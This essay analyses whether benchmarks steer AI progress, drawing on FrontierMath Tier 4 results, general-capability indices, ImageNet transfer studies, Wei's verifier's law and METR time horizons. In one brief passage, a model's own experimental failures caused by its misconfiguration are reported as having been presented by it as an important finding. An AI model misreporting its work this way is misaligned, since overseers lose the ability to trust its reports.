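FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, some of which can take an expert weeks. Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems. It published two as samples and tests models on the rest. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, which a computer can check. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (roughly, "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen"), a 2026 article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that the best score rose from about 5% at launch to 97.6% in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra solved the only problem no AI had yet solved. Epoch then declared the benchmark saturated.

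Some of the scores in between come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The score for Claude Fable 5 comes from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% | 6 of 48 |
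| GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% | 15 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% | 36 of 41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

Epoch AI changed the test during this period. In November 2025, it let models produce ten times as much text per problem because they were increasingly reaching the limit, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In June 2026, it corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7 others, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

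The corrections explain little of the overall rise. At least 29 of the 48 private problems needed no change. A score of about 5% at launch means two or three correct answers, and even if all of them were among those 29, the score on sound problems would have been only about 10%. The corrections could explain much more of the jump in the middle of the table. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% could have been as high as 62% on the sound problems, if all its correct answers were among the 29.

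Leaked answers are not a good explanation either. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, while Epoch kept the other 20 private. If OpenAI's models had memorised solutions, they should have done better on the 28. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the 28 and 50% of the private 20, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%. Epoch did not find the second difference statistically significant, but both differences are evidence against memorisation. Anthropic had no such access, and its Claude Fable 5 still reached 88%.

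Models did become much better at this kind of mathematics in 14 months, but they were also becoming better at mathematics in general. For example, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra includes a new result on gaps between prime numbers, a problem mathematicians had been working on without any benchmark. They had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 240 apart, and the model helped to lower this to 186. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google had also reported advances in mathematics. These results make the Tier 4 gain more likely to be real but harder to credit to Tier 4, since whatever improved the models' mathematics in general would have raised the score too.

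The companies' interest in mathematics may also have come before the benchmark. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned Epoch AI, which published the piece, to add harder problems. A company that pays for a harder mathematics test presumably already plans to improve its models at mathematics. The test could still have helped, for example by showing which training methods worked, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

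Fifty problems are also far too few to train a model on. If Tier 4 had a large effect, it was probably because companies wrote or bought many similar problems in order to do well on it. They might have done this anyway, since answers to such problems are easy to check.

Comparing mathematics with other abilities would help, but the available comparisons are weak. OpenAI's announcement also includes a test of reading printed sheet music for string quartets, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84. Few AI companies have probably prioritized sheet music, so this ability seems to have improved rapidly without a famous benchmark. But OpenAI chose which results to publish and probably wouldn't have featured an obscure test on which the model did badly.

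Differences between companies are more informative. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that, as of May 2026, Anthropic's models were consistently better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than their general level would predict. Anthropic had a strong coding business, and public mathematics benchmarks had been available to it all along, but they had not been enough to close this gap. Its score on Tier 4 then rose from under 10% in early 2026, with Opus 4.5, to 88% with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic may have decided to fix the weakness because the benchmark made it embarrassing, or its models may have improved at everything. Finding out which would require knowing what Anthropic changed in its training and why.

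The rise from 5% to 97.6% on Tier 4 overstates how close models have come to solving whatever a mathematician might ask. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), models attempt 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a proof checker verifies their work. GPT-6 Astra solved two with a budget of $300 per problem, and four other models, including Claude Fable 5, solved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved five in total. The comparison with Tier 4 is a little unfair, because models must also write their proofs in the checker's language, which can take far longer than finding the proof. Still, a model that gets nearly everything right on Tier 4 fails at most of the Erdős problems.

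## Do gains on benchmarked tasks spread to tasks nobody tests?

Models have improved at mathematics, programming and reading sheet music over the same period. This suggests the best argument against the idea that benchmarks steer progress, which is that one underlying ability may account for almost everything a model can do. If so, a developer who works to raise scores on any benchmark will improve the model at everything else too, and other benchmarks would have led to much the same models. In the effort model described earlier, effort on nearly any task would improve performance on the others instead of taking effort away from them.

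The argument depends on how much of the difference between models comes from such a shared ability, or general factor, and on whether that factor also affects performance on tasks without a benchmark.

### One scale for every model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a general factor from 1,324 scores, which cover 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They gave each model m a capability C_m, gave each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, and assumed that

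score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the S-shaped curve σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point, and it is steep when the tasks are about equally hard.

For example, GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

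A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predictions closest to the real scores. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs have a score, but the method can compare two models that share no benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks those two were tested on. Adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Epoch AI applies the same approach to newer data, on a different scale, in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

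Predictions based on a single number per model explained an average of 71% of the variation in real scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on benchmarks with more than 40.

Ho and colleagues also checked their capability scores against a measure from outside their data. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. The capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, were less accurate than guessing the average, even though METR's tasks are also largely software tasks. These comparisons involve few models, but if a broad average predicts programming better than a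 programming benchmark does, the choice of any one benchmark may not matter much.

### What one number leaves out

Ho and colleagues assumed that a single number describes each model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* drops this assumption and uses principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, then a second sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

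The first component explained about half of the variation. Twelve benchmarks account for 80% of its weight, each weighted between 0.19 and 0.30, so it is close to a plain average of scores in science, mathematics, programming and games. The second component was borderline statistically significant, and the rest looked like noise.

A model scores high on the second component if it is good at operating a computer or doing simulated office work, and bad at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in their formula's errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability predicted, and Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which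 uses images. The researchers call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things.

The half of the variation outside the first component reflects measurement error and differences in how people ran the tests, as well as specific ability. On the other hand, Epoch filled in missing scores from the most similar cases in the data, which probably makes the scores look more orderly than they are.

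The newest models still specialise. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has an ECI of 166, but scores 170 on an index of mathematics benchmarks and 164 on an index of software engineering benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.1 has a lower ECI of 164, but scores 167 on the software engineering index.

These differences are easier to judge when converted into time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points on the ECI and GPT-5 has 150. They are 0.84 units apart on the scale of Ho and colleagues, and the leading models gained 0.55 units a year, or about 13 ECI points. If the subject indices use the same scale as the ECI, the six points between GPT-6 Astra's mathematics and its software engineering equal five or six months of progress at that pace. The estimates also change slightly as results come in. By late October 2026, Mantell and Stewart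 (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166, two points above Lee's figure.

### Why the factor may stop at the edge of the benchmarks

Benchmark results are highly correlated partly because they compare models from different years. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 for those from the same category (a later passage on the same page reverses these two figures). But some of these benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test. Similarly, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged three to twelve because both increase with age, not because one causes the other.

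Epoch offers two explanations for the correlations: one underlying ability, or separate work on every ability at once. Both would produce nearly the same benchmark data. Suppose ten abilities have benchmarks and ten do not. If all twenty share a cause, they might all improve by 10 points a year, whichever ones have benchmarks. If developers instead work separately on each of the ten with benchmarks, those might improve by 10 points a year and the other ten by 2, so the choice of benchmarks would affect which abilities advance. The benchmark scores would be the same in both cases, and so would the general factor that a statistician would extract from them.

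Gains in AI have spread widely in some cases and stayed narrow in others. AlphaGo was better than any human at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Early language models, trained only to predict the next word of web text, overtook many specialised systems. The Claudiness analysis takes that second component as a bit of evidence that different abilities need separate work, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, because they would have less reason to buy it if every ability rose together. However, training on that data might itself produce wide gains.

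Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning and are far from covering all economically useful work. This is hard to fix because their method requires each benchmark to have scores from many models that were also tested on other benchmarks. It therefore leaves out obscure tests of unusual abilities, which are the tests that would show whether the factor extends beyond the popular benchmarks.

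The obvious experiment is to write a test of an unusual task and see whether the general factor predicts models' scores. But outsiders do not know what developers trained on, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual. Tests that leading models do badly on also get more attention than those they do well on, which would make specific weaknesses look more common than they are.

Games are among the better candidates. On EBR-bench, the board-game test of learning from experience, models at first scored well below an expert. Epoch AI reports that since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched top players. This may be because they play better from the start, not because they now learn from experience. Mantell and Stewart report an even faster change in the video game *Slay the Spire*, where the best models went from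 struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty within six months.

Few customers need a model that plays either game, so these gains are consistent with a broad underlying ability. But software can score a game immediately, and a developer could have trained on games for that reason, so the gains are a poor guide to abilities that are hard to score.

### From ImageNet to other pictures

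Vision researchers have tested transfer more directly, by trying models developed for ImageNet on other images. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2019), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested 16 networks on 12 datasets. When they left each network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it, the correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the other datasets was 0.99. When they continued training the whole network on the new images, the correlation was 0.96.

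On this evidence, years of competition over one benchmark had produced network designs that were better in general. But some common training techniques slightly raised accuracy on ImageNet while making the network much less useful for other tasks when it was reused without further training. And pretraining on ImageNet hardly helped on two small datasets, each with categories that were very similar to one another.

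Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, reached a very different result with 19 networks and six datasets that people had collected for practical purposes. Over the whole range of networks, from 57% to 83% accuracy on ImageNet, better ImageNet models tended to do better on the practical tasks as well. Among the networks above 70%, most of this relationship disappeared:

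| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain from 10 more points on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photos | 0.17 | 1.1 points |
| Grading eye disease caused by diabetes | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Classifying proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Identifying diseases of cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Classifying land in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 |

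The gains come from the slopes of the fitted lines, with every task scored from 0 to 100. They are more informative here than the correlations, because a correlation shrinks when the range of models is narrower, even if the underlying relationship stays the same.

A flat line could also mean that a task has no room left for improvement. This may be true of the satellite images, on which nearly every network scored between 98% and 99.4%. The eye-disease task did have room for improvement. Its dataset comes from a public competition whose winning entry scored 0.936, while the researchers' own improved versions of three ImageNet networks scored between 0.890 and 0.896. Varying the colours and angles of the training images alone raised the score by about 0.03, or 3 points on the table's scale. At the rate in the table, no possible improvement on ImageNet would raise it that much.

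Work aimed at the eye-disease task, done in a competition with its own leaderboard, produced gains that work aimed at ImageNet did not. This is some of the clearest evidence that benchmarks steer which capabilities advance. It does not measure the steering effect, because the medical organisation that ran the competition might have got the same improvements another way.

*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) extends the comparison to newer models and to ecology. It combines nine tasks, such as recognising individual beluga whales and identifying plankton under a microscope, and contains 3.1 million images. Across 46 models, ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in BioBench scores. When two models both score above 75% on ImageNet, Stevens estimates that the one with the higher ImageNet score does worse on BioBench about 30% of the time. That estimate uses a rank correlation of 0.42, but the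 paper also gives 0.55 for the same group of models.

Specialised training can help make up for a low general score. BioCLIP, trained on pictures of living things, scored 58.5% on ImageNet, against 83.9% for the general-purpose model CLIP, but came close to it on BioBench, with 34.3 to CLIP's 36.7. General improvement had not stopped helping altogether, since the best model on ImageNet among those listed, SigLIP 2, was also the best on BioBench.

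These studies differ mainly in their images. Fang and colleagues found that all 12 datasets in the 2019 study came from the web, often through keyword searches, as ImageNet's images did. So the 2019 study tested transfer from web photographs to other web photographs. Stevens adds that scientific tasks often involve thousands of similar categories, many of them rare, whereas ImageNet has 1,000 that are mostly easy to tell apart.

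The choice of models also affects how closely the two tests agree. Fang and colleagues mostly compared network designs, while Stevens compared finished models with very different training data. Several of these were specialist models not built for ImageNet, and including them lowers the agreement. Stevens also used each network unchanged, which underestimates what further training on a task could achieve. But that cannot be the main reason for the weak relationship, because the 2019 study found its strongest correlation with unchanged networks.

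Early gains on ImageNet also seem to have spread further than later ones. Fang and colleagues point out that the main discovery of the first ImageNet years was that large neural networks run on graphics chips work well, and that this improved almost everything in computer vision. Later refinements may have been more specific to ImageNet. If other benchmarks follow the same pattern, gains on a new benchmark could spread widely at first and then less and less, so a study of its first few years would overestimate how well its gains spread.

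### Equal on the index, unequal at work

Language models have much broader training than ImageNet networks did, so their gains could spread further. Open-world evaluations can test this by having models attempt real work that nobody has simplified for automatic grading. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own organisation, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Reviewers graded the results against the requirements a human employee would have to meet. In the October 2026 round, which tested six models on 11 tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

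That does not mean they could do 65% of the job, since an employee who handed in such work would have to redo it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their limit on text too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph even after seeing many examples of Epoch's simple style. Models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needs judgement. Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could already do it well enough.

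A low score on open-ended work is consistent with a general factor. In the formula of Ho and colleagues, it may just mean that the work is difficult and that every model will master it later. The scores would count against a general factor only if models with the same general capability performed very differently.

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

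The 17-point gap is large, but it comes from only 11 equally weighted tasks. A single task that one model gets entirely right and the other entirely wrong adds about 9 points to the gap between their averages. The graders also applied only Epoch's standards, which may happen to favour Claude.

In another comparison, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, but rate it poor at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect frontier models to be most valuable, such as chip design and finance, and left out others such as government and real estate. The choice of tasks can evidently decide which leading model looks best.

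Large gains have also appeared in freelance work, though benchmarks had mostly concentrated on other kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects, including architecture, video and audio work, that an AI agent completes at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent managed 2.5% when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. If the S-shaped curve applies here, this rise takes as large an increase in capability as going from 27% to 73%. Some of the rise came from better scaffolds.

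### When the average misleads the user

When an AI system's abilities are uneven, its average benchmark score can be a bad guide for users, whatever caused the unevenness. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models an organisation that chooses a system by its benchmark score but has a different mix of tasks from the benchmark. In the model, the system does worse in use than on the benchmark exactly when the organisation relies most on the tasks that the system handles worst.

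Suppose a model fails 2% of coding tasks and 30% of scheduling tasks. On a benchmark with nine coding tasks for every scheduling task, it fails 4.8% of the time. In an office with four scheduling tasks for every coding task, it fails 24.4% of the time. If the developer halves the coding failures, the benchmark failure rate drops by almost a fifth, to 3.9%, but the office failure rate drops by only 0.2 points, to 24.2%. A software company that used the model almost entirely for coding would have a lower failure rate than the benchmark's.

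*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a subtler problem, in which a benchmark can understate the uncertainty users face even if their tasks are spread evenly over everything a model might do. The model is reliable at certain points and less so in the gaps between them. Users land in wide gaps more often because those contain more tasks, but a benchmark may weight every gap equally. Suppose one gap is three times as wide as another, and the uncertainty is 3 in the wide gap and 1 in the narrow one. The benchmark's average is 2, but the average for users is 2.5 because three-quarters of their tasks fall in the wide gap. In the paper's baseline case, where the reliable points are scattered at random, users face twice the benchmark's average uncertainty.

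Both results are theoretical, and neither shows how far off real benchmarks are. Gans recommends that developers publish scores by type of task, so that each organisation can weight them by its own needs. Those scores would help only with the types of task that someone has tested.

### How much is common and how much is specific?

Over several years, the improvement shared across abilities is much larger than the differences between them, at least among abilities with benchmarks. The best ECI score rose from about 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. GPT-6 Astra scores 4 points higher in mathematics than its general level, which is about a ninth of that rise. But differences between abilities matter more when comparing rival models at any one time. By Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra is only two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall and three points behind it in software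 engineering.

The ratio of one to nine reflects how companies differ from each other and how one benchmarked subject differs from another. It is not an estimate of the steering effect and could greatly understate it. If every company worked towards the same benchmarks, all the benchmarked scores would rise together, and the whole effect would be counted as common rise. An ability that every company neglected would not appear in the calculation.

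Studies that go outside the usual benchmarks find that more of a model's performance is specific to the task. ImageNet accuracy explained only about a third of the variation in ecology scores, and two language models with nearly equal ECI scores differed by 17 points when tested on Epoch's own work. But these studies also found improvement on tasks that few developers were likely to be targeting. The lack of a benchmark therefore probably doesn't stop an ability from improving, though it may well slow the improvement. For the abilities furthest from mathematics and code, nobody has measured by how much.

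## Is it the benchmark that matters, or the ease of checking answers?

Models do best in coding and mathematics, which both have plenty of public benchmarks. But a computer can also easily check many of the answers in both fields, and companies will pay a great deal for a model that codes well. Any of these advantages could explain the lead. To separate their effects, we need to look at kinds of work that have some of these advantages but not others.

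### Wei's argument

In a 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the answer is to verify. He expects AI eventually to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Some tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Others are harder to check than to do, such as proposing a scientific hypothesis, which anyone can do but which may take years to test.

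Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify:

1. There is an objective truth, so people agree on which answers are good.
2. Checking an answer takes seconds.
3. It is possible to check many answers at once.
4. The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the answer.
5. The check can rank answers from better to worse, instead of only passing or failing them.

The second and third conditions matter because a model makes a huge number of attempts during reinforcement learning, and each one needs a score. If a check takes three seconds, a thousand machines can do 1.2 million checks in an hour. An expert who needed an hour for each answer would take about 600 working years to check that many.

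Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work in advance. Writing an answer key makes competition mathematics easy to check, and writing good tests does the same for code.

He gives no unit for verifiability, so nobody can test the "law" as an equation. It also applies only to "solvable" tasks, so a defender can always answer a counterexample by saying the task isn't solvable yet. For example, a computer can check the factors of a huge number by multiplying them together, but that doesn't give anyone a way to find them. We can test the weaker claim that, among tasks of similar difficulty, models improve faster at the ones that are easier to check.

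According to Wei, almost all the popular benchmarks of the past decade meet the first four conditions, and benchmarks that don't meet them struggle to become popular. If he is right, popular benchmarks and easy checking nearly always occur together, so we can't tell from most of the famous cases which one matters.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how quickly models should improve at different kinds of work if only one of the explanations were true.

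| Kind of work | Benchmarks drive progress | Easy checking drives progress | Demand drives progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing software | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Geometry puzzles that a computer can score, with no popular benchmark | Slow | Fast | Slow |
| Office work with a popular benchmark and human graders | Fast | Slow | Fast |
| Choosing a research direction, with no popular benchmark | Slow | Slow | Fast |

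Software repair, the usual example, is the only row on which all three agree. A general factor would make every row harder to interpret, because gains in one kind of work would spread to the others.

### Easy to check but not famous

One of Wei's examples belongs in the second row. The problem is to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a tighter packing than anyone had before. In this system, a language model writes programs and an automatic scorer selects the best ones to develop further. No popular benchmark ranked models on packing hexagons, and few customers would pay for it, so the example is good evidence that ease of checking matters. However, AlphaEvolve searched for a better answer to one problem, which is different from training a model that is better at geometry.

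Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides a counterexample. Epoch looked for changes of pace in four measures of capability. Progress sped up on three of them: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On these, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. Progress on the fourth, WeirdML, followed a single straight line, even though a computer scores that benchmark by measuring the accuracy of machine learning programs that models write.

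WeirdML is public and has an automatic checker, so progress on it should have sped up too if either benchmarks or easy checking were the driver. Epoch found no speedup, and suggests this is because models get only five attempts and no external tools, a setup that developers have not focused on in recent training. If so, neither a checker nor a benchmark speeds up progress much until a developer decides to train for that kind of task. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest change of pace.

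The timing of the other three speed-ups fits ease of checking better than the availability of benchmarks. Public tests of coding and mathematics existed for years before reasoning models arrived in 2024, when companies mostly changed how they trained and ran their models, including by using more reinforcement learning. But models also began to use more computing power for each answer in the same few months, and Epoch cannot separate the effects of these changes. Epoch also cannot tell whether progress on hard-to-check work sped up too, because the three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics.

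### Benchmarks with human graders

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, belongs in the third row. Experts from each occupation compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. OpenAI reported in its December 2025 announcement of GPT-5.2 that the model matched or beat the professional in 70.9% of comparisons, up from 38.8% for GPT-5, released four months earlier.

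Such a fast rise without an automatic checker counts against a strict reading of Wei's law. The benchmark explanation and the demand explanation both predict it, and we can't use GDPval to decide between them, since companies have good reason to want models that do office work well. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents its new models as "a new standard for professional work". OpenAI also built GDPval and knew better than anyone what its graders like. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, so the company's own series of scores doesn't extend to that model.

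HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, looks similar but is a weaker test. It contains 5,000 conversations about health. Doctors wrote a rubric for each one, listing what a good reply should or shouldn't do, and a language model grades replies against it. At launch, OpenAI's o3 scored 60%, against 32% for the older GPT-4o. The doctors did their work in advance, much as Wei describes, so a developer could use the same automatic grading to compute rewards in training. The rise on HealthBench is therefore compatible with all three explanations.

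People can also grade models directly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) includes AA-3D, on which human graders rate the interactive 3D scenes that models build. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 1,318 points, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 1,271. It is affordable to pay people to compare a few dozen models, but not to score every attempt in a training run. A human-graded benchmark can therefore give developers a target without a cheap way to train for it.

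Demand also influences which benchmarks exist. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) justify the choice of fields in their benchmark, *GDPx*, by predicting that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from sectors that get a high return on the most capable models. They think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, and Kan and colleagues later criticized GDPval for doing so. The best model scored only 12% when GDPx came out, but this is little evidence about whether demand drives progress, since people usually design new benchmarks to be hard. If scores on GDPx now rise quickly, it will be difficult to credit the benchmark, because its builders picked fields where they already expected companies to spend.

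### Open problems in mathematics

In 2026 AI models solved open mathematical problems that were not on any benchmark, and researchers checked many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. The improved result on gaps between primes, described earlier, also addressed a research problem rather than a test question. Few customers need a theorem in number theory, so commercial demand is a poor explanation for this progress, although the publicity is valuable to the companies.

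The essay *Rethinking verifiability* makes a distinction that helps explain why mathematics might do so well. For some tasks, such as a coding problem that comes with its own tests, a computer can check an answer even if nobody has solved the problem before. For others, such as competition mathematics and FrontierMath's Tier 4, it can check an answer only because someone already has the solution. An open problem written in Lean belongs to the first group, since the computer can recognise a correct proof without having seen one. A developer with such a checker doesn't need to wait for anyone to publish a benchmark with an answer key.

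This favours the checking explanation, but a proof checked in Lean may come from a model that was trained without Lean. The model might have learned most of its mathematics from problems with known answers, including some that resemble benchmark items. Lean also checks only whether the proof establishes the statement it is given, so a person still has to check that the statement matches the original problem.

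### Open-ended work

If ease of checking matters most, models should fall behind on work whose quality takes time and judgement to assess. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but object that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily verifiable results. In their own project, CRUX, leading agents attempted open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

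This is good evidence of a gap at one point in time, but showing that the gap is growing would take at least two rounds of evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues describe these as first results and plan to repeat the evaluation with newer models. The gap also fits the benchmark explanation about as well as the checking explanation, because open-ended research has few recognised benchmarks. Or writing a publishable paper may simply be harder than most of the verifiable tasks that models complete.

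OpenAI's evidence on its own agents has the same problem. *Research acceleration* (2026), which examines how much agents speed up the company's research, reports that the agents do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, which are more verifiable but also easier.

Performance is also uneven within a single field. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). Coding has public benchmarks, automatic checks and eager customers, and inference code is valuable to any AI company. So labelling whole fields "checkable" or "in demand" hides a lot of variation, some of which probably comes from how difficult each task is.

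The ease of checking answers does not easily explain differences between companies on its own. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering. Both companies have access to compilers and proof checkers, so their choices about what to work on must account for some of the difference. Anthropic's large coding business is an obvious reason for it to focus on software engineering.

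### When the tests ran out

METR's time horizon offers another test. If a public benchmark pulls an ability upwards, progress should slow once the benchmark no longer separates the best models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less. By early 2026 models were near the top of that range, and the test could barely measure the newest ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans about 3.6 doublings, or roughly two years of progress at the pace from 2019 to 2025.

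In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report continued rapid progress and growing difficulty in measuring it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, adds that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The models kept improving in a range that METR's old tasks hardly covered, so those tasks can't have driven the improvement.

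Two reanalyses examine how reliable METR's time horizon trend is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also change if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, but METR has not released the data needed to test this. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, so progress through that range looks faster than it was. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. The 2026 models have time horizons far above 30 minutes, so this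 flaw shouldn't affect the recent trend much.

This is still evidence about only one benchmark. Developers had other public coding benchmarks in 2026, some far from saturated, which could have given them a reason to keep improving. Developers could also have used private tests of longer tasks.

The update's judgement tasks are more surprising. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the evaluations. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both explanations predicted slow progress, because evaluation design has no automatic checker and no popular benchmark. Models improved anyway, perhaps because general reasoning helps or because AI companies badly want models that can do research. Still, METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and on another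 task models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, which also makes it hard to tell whether these tasks are lagging further behind.

### Public and private benchmarks

Someone who believes that benchmarks steer progress can reply that a set of tasks with a checker is effectively a benchmark, because a developer that trains on automatically scored tasks will also use some of them to compare versions of its model. If so, Wei's law describes steering by private benchmarks, and part of the disagreement is about whether public benchmarks matter.

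Outsiders can see very little of the private supply of tests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. If private tests help give a company an advantage, the most influential benchmarks may be unknown to outsiders.

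The reply is partly right, but it understates the difference between a private set of tasks and a public benchmark. Both can supply rewards and guide decisions inside a company, but a public benchmark also lets customers and rivals see who is ahead. SWE-bench could not have worked without unit tests or something similar to check answers. If it had never existed, developers would still have had unit tests and could have written their own bug-repair tasks. For code, then, the checker seems to matter more than any public benchmark built on it. A new public benchmark should make the most difference when it gives developers a new way to check answers, as HealthBench did with its doctors' rubrics.

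## Does scoring a safety property make models safer?

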